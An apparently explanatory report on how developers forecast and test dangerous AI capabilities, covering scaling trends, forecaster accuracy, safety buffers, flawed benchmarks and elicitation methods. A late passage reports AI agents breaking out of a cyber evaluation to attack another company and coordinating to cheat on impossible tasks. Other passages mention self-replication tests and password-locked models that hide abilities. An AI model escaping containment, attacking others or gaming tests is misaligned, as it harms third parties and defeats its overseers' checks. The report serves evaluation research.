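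### Forecasting abilities that have no doubling time

Many thresholds cannot be expressed as a task length. For example, a developer that fears a model could "significantly help" a novice with a biological weapon will have a score on some proxy task. That score is usually a percentage, which can't keep doubling. Forecasters have several ways to predict such scores.

The most direct way to forecast evaluation scores is to plot them against the computing power used in training. A developer trains a series of small models with the same design and data, tests each one, and fits a curve to predict the score of the large model it plans to train. This works well for training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. It works less well for difficult tasks, because the small models may all score zero, leaving no trend to extend. The forecast also stops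 applying if the developer changes its training method.

Forecasters can fit observational scaling laws to existing models instead of training new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so forecasters can summarise dozens of scores in a few numbers that represent general ability. They then estimate how performance on the task of interest has risen with general ability, and extrapolate. The models come from many developers and were trained in different ways, so the result depends less on any one training method. But the models have to be available for testing, and outsiders may not have access to a company's strongest model. The prediction can also be far off for a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

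Another approach, described by Snell and colleagues in 2024, is to bring the ability out early by fine-tuning weaker models, which means giving them extra training on examples of the task. The ability then appears in models that would otherwise have failed. By varying the number of examples, researchers can estimate how much stronger a model must be to succeed without any. The drawback for a dangerous capability is that someone has to assemble the training examples and make a model more dangerous. The results also help evaluators judge what an attacker who obtained the weights could do, since the attacker could fine-tune the model in the same way.

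All of these methods assume that abilities develop with some regularity, but researchers disagree about how much. Large models have sometimes gained an ability that smaller ones seemed to lack entirely, a pattern known as emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests.

A test score can seem to rise suddenly even when the model's skill at each step has improved gradually. Suppose a problem has ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time solves the whole problem about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step it solves 11 percent, at 90 percent it solves 35 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. A forecaster who gives credit for individual steps can see the rise coming much earlier.

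Giving partial credit is a good way to design a test, but harm can still arrive suddenly even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person who fails at one of them may end up with nothing. Partial credit helps only if the test designers know which steps matter.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026) reported a more exact kind of warning in very small models. It studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence when it comes up again after being seen once. Before induction appears, a simpler component forms that carries information about the preceding word. Howe trained 30 tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which differed only in their random starting values. The simpler component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the training run. Howe also trained 15 models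 that could not develop induction, and the warning sign appeared in none of them. A rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the models would gain induction, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then tried to make the method fail. In a new artificial language, the simpler component was useful for other reasons, so it formed whether or not induction could follow. The warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not develop the ability. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early sign of the behaviour itself. The gap was also unstable, and more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step.

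Barnett and Thiergart raised these difficulties about precursors, and here they appear at a scale small enough to test. Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows what the precursor inside the network is, and a company that trains one enormous model has no set of blocked models to check for false alarms. The result covers one ability and comes from one researcher with one graphics card, but it does suggest what a developer would need before relying on a precursor.

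### How forecasters have done

The alternative to a formula is to ask people for forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent.

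The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general caution about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI progress. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not clearly beat that rule. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which favours extending a trend, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

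*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a later study by the institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about several possible advances in language models, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The median expert thought such advances would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030.

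Models had already reached this capability. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched a group of top virologists as of April 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably met another of the listed capabilities, and that some of this happened within months of the survey. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the median answer would have started at least five years too late. This error is more serious because the experts thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. In a related scenario, they expected protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders to bring it back down to 0.4 percent.

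Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. It included questions about the risk levels in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which ran from low to critical. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results.

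| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises to medium | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's model autonomy risk level rises to medium | Low | 65% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises to high | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises to high | Medium | 40% likely | No answer, category removed |
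| Best score on Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated them on Cybench, and were nearly exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because of the scrutiny that would follow.

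People gave poor reasons for their forecasts on the weapons question, although a forecast of 30 percent is not refuted when the event occurs. They argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help to someone with basic training. They underestimated how soon models could provide that help.

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, before the question was resolved. In *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, AI Digest expected to mark the question as ambiguous. Epoch AI later marked it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. So the result depends partly on how someone interprets a threshold that OpenAI no longer uses.

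Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media account. They judged their own uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well. Participants could give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 70 percent of the ranges for Cybench, about 77 percent for FrontierMath, and between 85 and 87 percent for the other three benchmarks.

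For someone preparing a test, the range is more useful than the median. If the median forecast is well judged, a test finished on that date has an even chance of being late. A developer that wants only a 10 percent chance of being late should plan to finish by the date by which forecasters give the capability a 10 percent chance of arriving.

Even a one-year forecast can go out of date within weeks. While the AI 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 24 percent on FrontierMath. That was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of the following year.

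A developer can sometimes predict near-term capabilities better than outsiders because it already has the next model. AI Digest quotes a warning that OpenAI gave with its Deep Research system, before it released o3. OpenAI considered its models close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and expected them to cross that threshold soon. The warning left little time to build a new test, but enough to start work on safeguards.

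Specialists still get surprised. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but METR estimated about 2 times.

Some policies now require developers to forecast their models' progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for informal estimates, at each round of full testing, of how much better a model would do by the next round, and described making these estimates as an open research question. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories should estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. A written forecast gives outsiders a date to compare with the state of the tests, though it can't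 guarantee lead time.

### Testing intervals and safety buffers

Because forecasts are unreliable, developers also retest their models and leave a safety buffer below the threshold. The buffer has to cover any capability gains between one test and the time the developer acts on the next.

Anthropic's 2025 policy kept the rule of retesting after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also called for retesting after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, which covers progress made without a larger training run. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate how much they added to capabilities.

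Suppose a developer retests every six months and takes one month to decide. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on one test, and seven months pass before the developer acts. The buffer must cover at least the growth in those seven months, plus the growth during any time still needed to finish the safeguards. For the eight-hour threshold, with five months of work on safeguards, the trigger would have to be as follows:

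| Doubling time | Growth in seven months | Trigger if safeguards are ready | Trigger if safeguards take five more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 4 hours | About 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | About 2 hours 25 minutes | 1 hour |
| 89 days | 5.3 times | About 1 hour 30 minutes | About 28 minutes |

At the fastest rate, a developer with unfinished safeguards should act when its model can manage half-hour tasks, even though the danger begins at eight hours. If the model can already manage one-hour tasks, the developer gains nothing by waiting for a test result and might as well build the safeguards at once. Having them ready in advance would roughly triple the task length at which the developer should act, a bigger gain than testing every three months instead of every six.

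The table assumes smooth growth, but time horizons can jump when a new model is released. Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That one release could have used up a buffer of less than a factor of two.

The buffer also has to allow for measurement error. In January 2026 METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The central figure is well short of eight hours, but the upper end is over 12. A developer that had promised to apply safeguards unless it could rule out a value of eight hours would have had to apply them to Opus 4.5, months before a central estimate passed that threshold. A developer following this rule will sometimes apply safeguards to a model that doesn't need them.

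Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would also leave headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model after testing or a thief improved a stolen copy, though it conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

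As an early checkpoint for automated AI research, Anthropic used an easier ability, carrying out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Until a model could do this, Anthropic would treat both of its research thresholds as ruled out. Once a model could, Anthropic would begin testing for the full thresholds, and it aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

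METR's figures give only a rough idea of how much notice this provided, because a 50 percent time horizon is a looser standard than the ability to do a wide range of such tasks. On its central estimates, the best models went from the bottom of Anthropic's range to beyond the top in ten months, with o3 reaching two hours in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 passing eight hours in February 2026.

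## Building tests that current models fail

If evaluators finish a test before any model has the capability it measures, every existing model should fail it. This makes the test hard to design, because nobody has seen what a pass looks like. It also makes the test hard to check, because models would also fail a broken test.

### Tests that can only reassure

Most dangerous-capability evaluations are rule-out tests, like the chemistry and biology questions Karnofsky described. Failing one suggests that a model lacks the capability, but passing does not show that the model has it.

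In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagined the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Models already scored as well as the top 1 percent of Biology Olympiad entrants, but they might only have been recalling facts anyone can look up. The UK's AI Safety Institute therefore had experts write questions that a search engine couldn't answer. The best models did as well as biology PhD students who had internet access and an hour for each question.

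This was still a test of knowledge. FutureHouse, a start-up that builds AI for science, gave models laboratory procedures that had gone wrong and asked them to find the fault. The models did much worse than PhD-level researchers, although only the researchers could use tools. At this point the developer could release its model with some confidence.

But next year's model might pass. Critics could then say that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask, or couldn't measure a microlitre without contaminating the sample. So the company would run a study with novices in a real laboratory. If the model helped them, critics could reply that the practice virus was easier to make than smallpox, that terrorists rarely have a professional laboratory, or that an attacker would still need to obtain materials and plan an attack. Each objection is reasonable, but if the company responds to every pass by commissioning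 a harder test, it will never act on a result.

Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify securing the model weights or pausing development. If a model really was dangerous by then, nobody would have a test that could convince the decision-makers. Part of this had come true by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. Apollo Research had already found noteworthy results in its tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, but struggled to draw clear conclusions from them or turn them into concrete recommendations for the company.

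AI systems also master new tests faster than they used to. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reports that they took five years to surpass people on an image-recognition contest that began in 2010. They took about one year on GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, and two years on its harder successor. A company that waits until a model passes one test before it starts building the next may have no useful test in the meantime.

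### Working backwards from a convincing test

Righetti proposes starting with the result that would justify costly action, designing a test that could produce it, and compromising only where safety and money require it. His ideal is a randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half get an AI mentor and half get only the internet. Each person has $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage. They have to find and adapt the procedure, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills. Anyone who succeeds wins a large prize.

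This is close to Karnofsky's limit eval, but Righetti particularly wants people to agree in advance on what would count as convincing. An early OpenAI study of biological risk shows why this is difficult. Experts marked participants' written answers, and the researchers treated a mark of at least 8 out of 10 as a reason for increased concern. They admitted that they had chosen this threshold fairly arbitrarily and that it depended heavily on who did the marking.

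The trial would cost far more than anything companies had announced in 2024, and the amount would depend on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 50 percent with a model. About 20 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and the participants' budgets would total $2 million. If the success rates were 5 and 15 percent, each group would need about 140 people and the budgets would total $14 million. Laboratories, supervisors and prizes would cost extra.

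This kind of trial is also slow. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a 153-participant laboratory trial that tested models from mid-2025. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

Teaching people to make viruses also raises an ethical problem. Righetti suggested using a defective virus that could cause only mild, treatable symptoms, with an expert ready to intervene. A trusted team working with the police could carry out the most dangerous steps separately. These precautions are sensible, but each one adds a difference between the trial and a real attack that critics can point to.

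People may still disagree about the result. Righetti asked whether it would be frightening enough to justify drastic action if 5 percent of novices succeeded, or whether it would have to be 50 percent. A reader of his essay suggested several levels of test, each for a different degree of danger. In another exchange, a reader asked what would follow if both groups often succeeded. Someone replied that this would be bad news, and that safeguards on the model would then do little to reduce the danger.

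None of these objections justifies adding harder tests without deciding which results would make the company act. A company can decide this before it can afford the trial. It can also run an early version of the trial with human experts in place of the AI mentor, as Karnofsky proposed, and then use cheaper tests to check whether models can give the level of advice that novices turn out to need.

### Getting information from a failure

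A test that counts only complete success may give every model a score of zero until one passes. Evaluators then couldn't tell how fast models were approaching the threshold. They can learn more by dividing the task into stages and counting how many a model completes. AISI does this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and METR gave OpenAI's o1-preview partial credit on machine-learning research tasks it couldn't finish.

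Models often fail early in a multi-stage task, which leaves the later stages untested. In a 2024 study of whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves, Phuong and colleagues tested each stage separately by starting the model with the files and settings that a successful agent would have at that point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of their tasks, which had four stages. Two of Google's Gemini models each made ten unaided attempts at every stage and failed them all.

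Phuong and colleagues estimated a chance of success for each stage and multiplied the four together:

> chance of completing the task = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Before the test, they treated every value of each *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten failures at a stage, a value as high as 28 percent is barely plausible for that stage. All four values are unlikely to be that high, and multiplying them gives a much smaller number. The upper limit for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the complete task, analysed in the same way, would have given an upper limit of about 1 in 12. Testing by stages therefore supports a far stronger claim from the same number of attempts.

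The stronger claim assumes that the stages are independent and that a prepared starting point resembles one the model would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that Højmark and colleagues, also in 2024, found that estimates from stages can understate how often models complete the whole task. For example, an agent might find a route that skips a stage its testers thought necessary. Even if the limit is correct, it applies only to a single attempt. If the true chance were 1 in 2,700, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 31 percent chance of at least one success.

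The number of completed stages can also give a false impression of how far a model is from completing the whole task. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time at three stages and 5 percent of the time at the fourth completes the task in fewer than 4 percent of attempts. If its successor also reaches 90 percent at the fourth stage, that rate rises to 66 percent. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate at every stage, so that readers can see when a single weakness is holding the model back.

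If evaluators grade tasks by how long they take a skilled person, as METR does for its time horizons, they can see models improve on the shorter tasks while still failing all the longest ones. Evaluators can also give people and models the same task and compare their scores as they work. METR did this with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told Pillay that the team had expected AI agents to solve problems up to a certain size and mostly fail beyond it. With enough time and resources, the agents often came close to the median engineer in the study. They did best in the first two hours and later got stuck on early mistakes. METR would have missed both findings if it had only recorded whether the agents passed.

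Experts can grade work that no program can judge. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes First Proof, a test whose second batch had ten hard mathematics problems. Two or three referees graded the answers to each problem on a four-level scale, from essentially flawless to rejected. For the middle grades, they also recorded whether the faults were mathematical errors or poor citations. An ordinary test would fail both an answer with one repairable gap and a nonsensical answer, but the repairable one is a stronger sign that next year's model could solve the problem.

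Testers can also measure how much human help a model needs. CSIS says that a dangerous-capability evaluation should report, among other things, the remaining human interventions. In one simple scheme, the model proposes several next steps and an expert chooses the best. Choosing one of eight gives the model log₂ 8, or three, bits of information. If the expert has to choose five times before the model succeeds, the model needed 15 bits of help. A later model that succeeds after two such choices needed only six bits, even though both models score zero without help.

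This measure depends on the helper's skill, which is useful when evaluators want to know who could misuse the model. A trained biologist may be able to give the missing hints when a novice cannot, in which case the biologist could use the model to cause harm before the novice could.

These methods all make a test easier to score but may make it less realistic. Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research, told Pillay that scientific rigour often trades off against realism. A real attacker has no prepared starting points or list of stages. Evaluators who use partial credit should therefore still include some attempts at the whole task without help.

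### How sparse tests delay the warning

Evaluators with a fixed budget have to decide how difficult to make their tests. Tests just above the ability of current models show the next improvement, but models soon outgrow them. Tests near the danger threshold stay useful longer, but they may show nothing for years. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a simple mathematical account of this choice.

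In this framework, danger lies on a single scale from 0 to 10, and an AI system's true level rises over time. Testers don't know the true level, so they use the level of the most dangerous ability that any test has detected instead. A test can't detect an ability above the true level, and whether it detects one below that level depends on the test's quality.

The detection rate, *k*, describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. If *k* is constant, the chance that testers still haven't noticed a crossing when the system is *x* points past the threshold is:

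> exp(−*kx*)

The exponential appears because every small advance past the threshold is another chance to detect the crossing, which stays hidden only if the tests miss it every time. If the quality of the tests varies along the scale, testers calculate the exponent by multiplying the rate in each part by the length of that part and adding the results.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong tester with a weak one that has a quarter of its detection rate. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their published results. At a rate of 2, the tests have an 86 percent chance of detecting a crossing within one point of the threshold, compared with 39 percent at a rate of 0.5. In the table, a miss means that the testers still haven't detected the crossing when the system reaches 10. The lag is the average delay, in points on the scale, when they do detect it.

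| Tests | Threshold | Strong tester | Weak tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good from 0 to 10 | 5 | Lag 0.5, almost no misses | Lag 1.5, just under 10% missed |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above 6 | 5 | Lag just under 0.5, about 10% missed | Lag 1.27, about 40% missed |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above 6 | In the poorly tested part | Lag about 1, over 80% missed | Lag about 1, over 80% missed |

With equally good tests, the weak tester has five points left above the threshold, so its chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8 percent. If the rate falls to 0.1 above 6, the tester has one point at the old rate and four at the new one, and the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41 percent. The average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 even though the tester hasn't improved, because the average leaves out misses, which now include many crossings the tester would have noticed late.

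In the last row, the strong tester loses its advantage because its good tests all lie below the threshold. A threshold at 8, for example, leaves two points at a rate of 0.1, so either tester misses the crossing 82 percent of the time. A company could have an excellent record of measuring current models and still would probably miss the crossing its policy depends on.

The scale has no real-world unit. If one point represented one doubling of the time horizon, and a doubling took four months, the weak tester in the first row would learn of the crossing about six months late.

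Putting all the good tests above 6 has a different drawback. Testers eventually notice the crossing, about one point later than if they had tested evenly, but until then they have little idea where the system is on the scale. When it reaches 5, their average estimate is only about 1. They may see no trend, conclude that the danger is remote, and cut the budget for further tests.

Bova and colleagues advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the estimated frontier and harder ones. Testers who work only near the frontier tend to underestimate it and place the next tests too low, so the errors build up. Those who work only at the threshold can't see a trend approaching it, and they get no warning if serious harm begins below it. Bova and colleagues recommend building new tests at or near the threshold even when progress looks slow and regular. They also recommend that testers write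 down beforehand which results they expect if their current estimate is right and which they expect if it is too low.

They also argue that waiting makes the job harder, because a team that starts late has to build the same coverage in less time and has seen less of the trend it would use to decide where to begin. In one simulation, commercial pressure reduces spending on new tests as AI systems improve. The early tests still work for a while, and the estimates become more accurate. Then the systems become too capable for those tests to measure, and a large error appears just past the threshold.

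These results depend on strong assumptions. Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale, although a real model can be far along in cyber attack and weak in biology. They also assume that tests never give false alarms, but a real model may pass a test because it has seen the answers. They tried to apply their account to published evaluations from METR and Apollo Research and concluded that the detection rates would be hard to infer. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, and evaluators shouldn't use them to estimate how often real tests miss dangerous capabilities.

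Under the formula, a crossing can also be detected only after it happens. A developer that wants a warning in advance has to place its trigger below the level it considers dangerous. For a 90 percent chance of noticing that a model has crossed the trigger before it reaches the danger level, this safety buffer has to be at least ln(10) ÷ *k* points wide. That is 1.2 points for the strong tester and 4.6 points, nearly half the scale, for the weak one. Better tests therefore let a developer wait longer before restricting a model.

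### Checking a test that nothing has passed

A task with a wrong answer key or missing instructions looks like a difficult one, because every model fails it. Such tasks are a worse problem for a rule-out test than for an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a developer has promised to act when a model scores 70 percent, and a third of the tasks are impossible. A perfect model would score 67 percent, so the developer would never have to act.

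Choosing tasks because current models fail them increases the proportion of faulty ones. Pillay reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of academic questions, accepted only questions that no existing model could answer. Suppose that 10 percent of submitted questions are faulty, and that models fail all of those and 20 percent of the sound ones. If only the questions that models fail are kept, about 36 percent of them will be faulty. Designers should therefore check the questions again after filtering for difficulty.

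The simplest check is a reference solution, a known answer that the scoring program accepts. Each problem in SWE-bench, the collection of software repairs, has one because the designers took both the problem and its solution from a real project. The scoring program runs checks that fail on the original code and pass once the reference repair is applied. This proves that the software works and that at least one solution exists, but not that the program will accept other correct solutions.

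That weakness remained after an expensive attempt to remove it. In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws.

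In 35.5 percent, the scoring program required details irrelevant to whether the repair worked. For one problem it looked for a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8 percent, it checked for features that nobody had asked for. One project had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them, but the program checked all three.

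Since OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 percent of the 500. But the best model's score was then 80.9 percent, so these flaws, rather than limits in the model's ability, could account for most of the 19 percent it still failed.

Human solvers can find flaws in a task that are hard to notice with the reference solution in view. They should get the same instructions and tools as the model, without seeing the solution. A programmer whose good repair fails because the instructions didn't mention a required function name will complain, but reviewers who read the task beside its solution can easily miss the omission. The solvers' working times also show how hard the task is, which METR's method requires anyway.

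People who can solve the most difficult tasks are harder to find. A typical problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, takes specialists several hours, and the hardest take several days. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, but Epoch AI's associate director told Pillay in 2024 that around 10 percent probably had incorrect solutions. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, after human checks, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that a corrected edition had addressed errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12.

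The underestimate affected what people believed about AI. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems and concluded that another 20 percent were probably beyond the models of the time. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could account for most or all of that 20 percent.

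An independent audit is another check, and it works best when auditors use more than one method. After its findings about SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

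An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. The two methods agree fairly well, but both depended on the same filter and could have missed faults in the other 445 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks with checks so loose that an incomplete repair can pass.

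Models score higher when checks are loose or when they have already seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them it inferred an unstated requirement from remembered release notes for the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

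An impossible task can hide a dangerous capability, and a leaked answer can make a harmless model look dangerous. These errors don't reliably cancel out. Designers can reduce leaks by writing new tasks and keeping them private, but then fewer people can look for mistakes. Giving a private test to a few independent auditors is a reasonable compromise.

These tests covered programming and mathematics, where experts are plentiful and a program can check the answers. No comparable public audit exists for the classified or confidential tests for weapons-related capabilities, so nobody can say whether their error rates are higher or lower. A developer that relies on such a test should at least state who solved the tasks, under what conditions, and how many tasks auditors rejected.

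Some tests concern work that no person has done, so designers have no reference solution or human solver. They can still use problems whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Specialists have written each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI systems may prove or disprove each statement, so a problem is still useful if its statement turns out to be false. A success is convincing if the Lean version states the problem correctly. Failure is harder to interpret, because a problem may be far beyond any model or may have no proof at all. Designers can make failure more informative by including solved problems of increasing difficulty.

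An impossible task can also provoke bad behaviour. CSIS cites a timeline of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, in which AI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked another company. Weeks earlier, according to the timeline, models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. Evaluators should therefore check that a task is solvable before giving it to a capable agent, and let the agent report that it can't finish.

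Developers have to keep checking a test after it is in use. OpenAI found that newer models made it practical to inspect tasks in much greater depth, so some faults will be found only when models are close to passing. Fixing them then changes the test just as its result begins to matter. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, it kept the old edition available and rescored some earlier models on the new one. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

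## Making sure a failed test means the model cannot do it

A model that has a dangerous capability can still fail a sound test for it, perhaps because the instructions were vague, the model had no way to run code, or the tester stopped it too early.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well with the prompts that testers use. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. Testing can therefore show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt may exist.

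A tester who underestimates a model because the token limit was too low loses lead time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours, at 80 percent success, on AISI's narrow cyber tasks when each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With a limit of 50 million tokens, the time horizon was roughly 14 hours. This sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A developer with an eight-hour threshold that tested at the lower limit would think it had eight months left, but the model would already exceed the threshold for anyone willing to pay for the higher limit.

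### Prompts, tools and agent software

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, and the next easiest is better tools. Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, tried both on a benchmark from Meta. In one set of tasks, a model reads a small program and has to supply an input that exploits a memory flaw. Meta had found that no model did very well. But Meta had instructed the models to reply with only the answer, so they could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right.

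Glazunov and Brand gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on their answers. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
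| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2 to 71 percent with one attempt each time, so the new set-up accounts for the whole rise. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained only three points from the same tools, which widened the gap between the two models from one point with Meta's prompt to 67. A developer that used only Meta's prompt would have seen almost no progress from one model to the next.

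More attempts could not make up for the missing tools. GPT-4 Turbo reached 20 percent with Meta's prompt, all of it from partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 50 percent.

The prompt also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash had been failing largely because it hadn't been told what the task was. Meta's wording never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability, and at first Glazunov and Brand didn't mention it either. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose from 26 to 72 percent at 20 attempts.

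Better elicitation can also expose faults in a test. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76 percent with tools and 20 attempts, but some of the programs could be crashed in an easy, unintended way. After Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw, the score fell to 55 percent.

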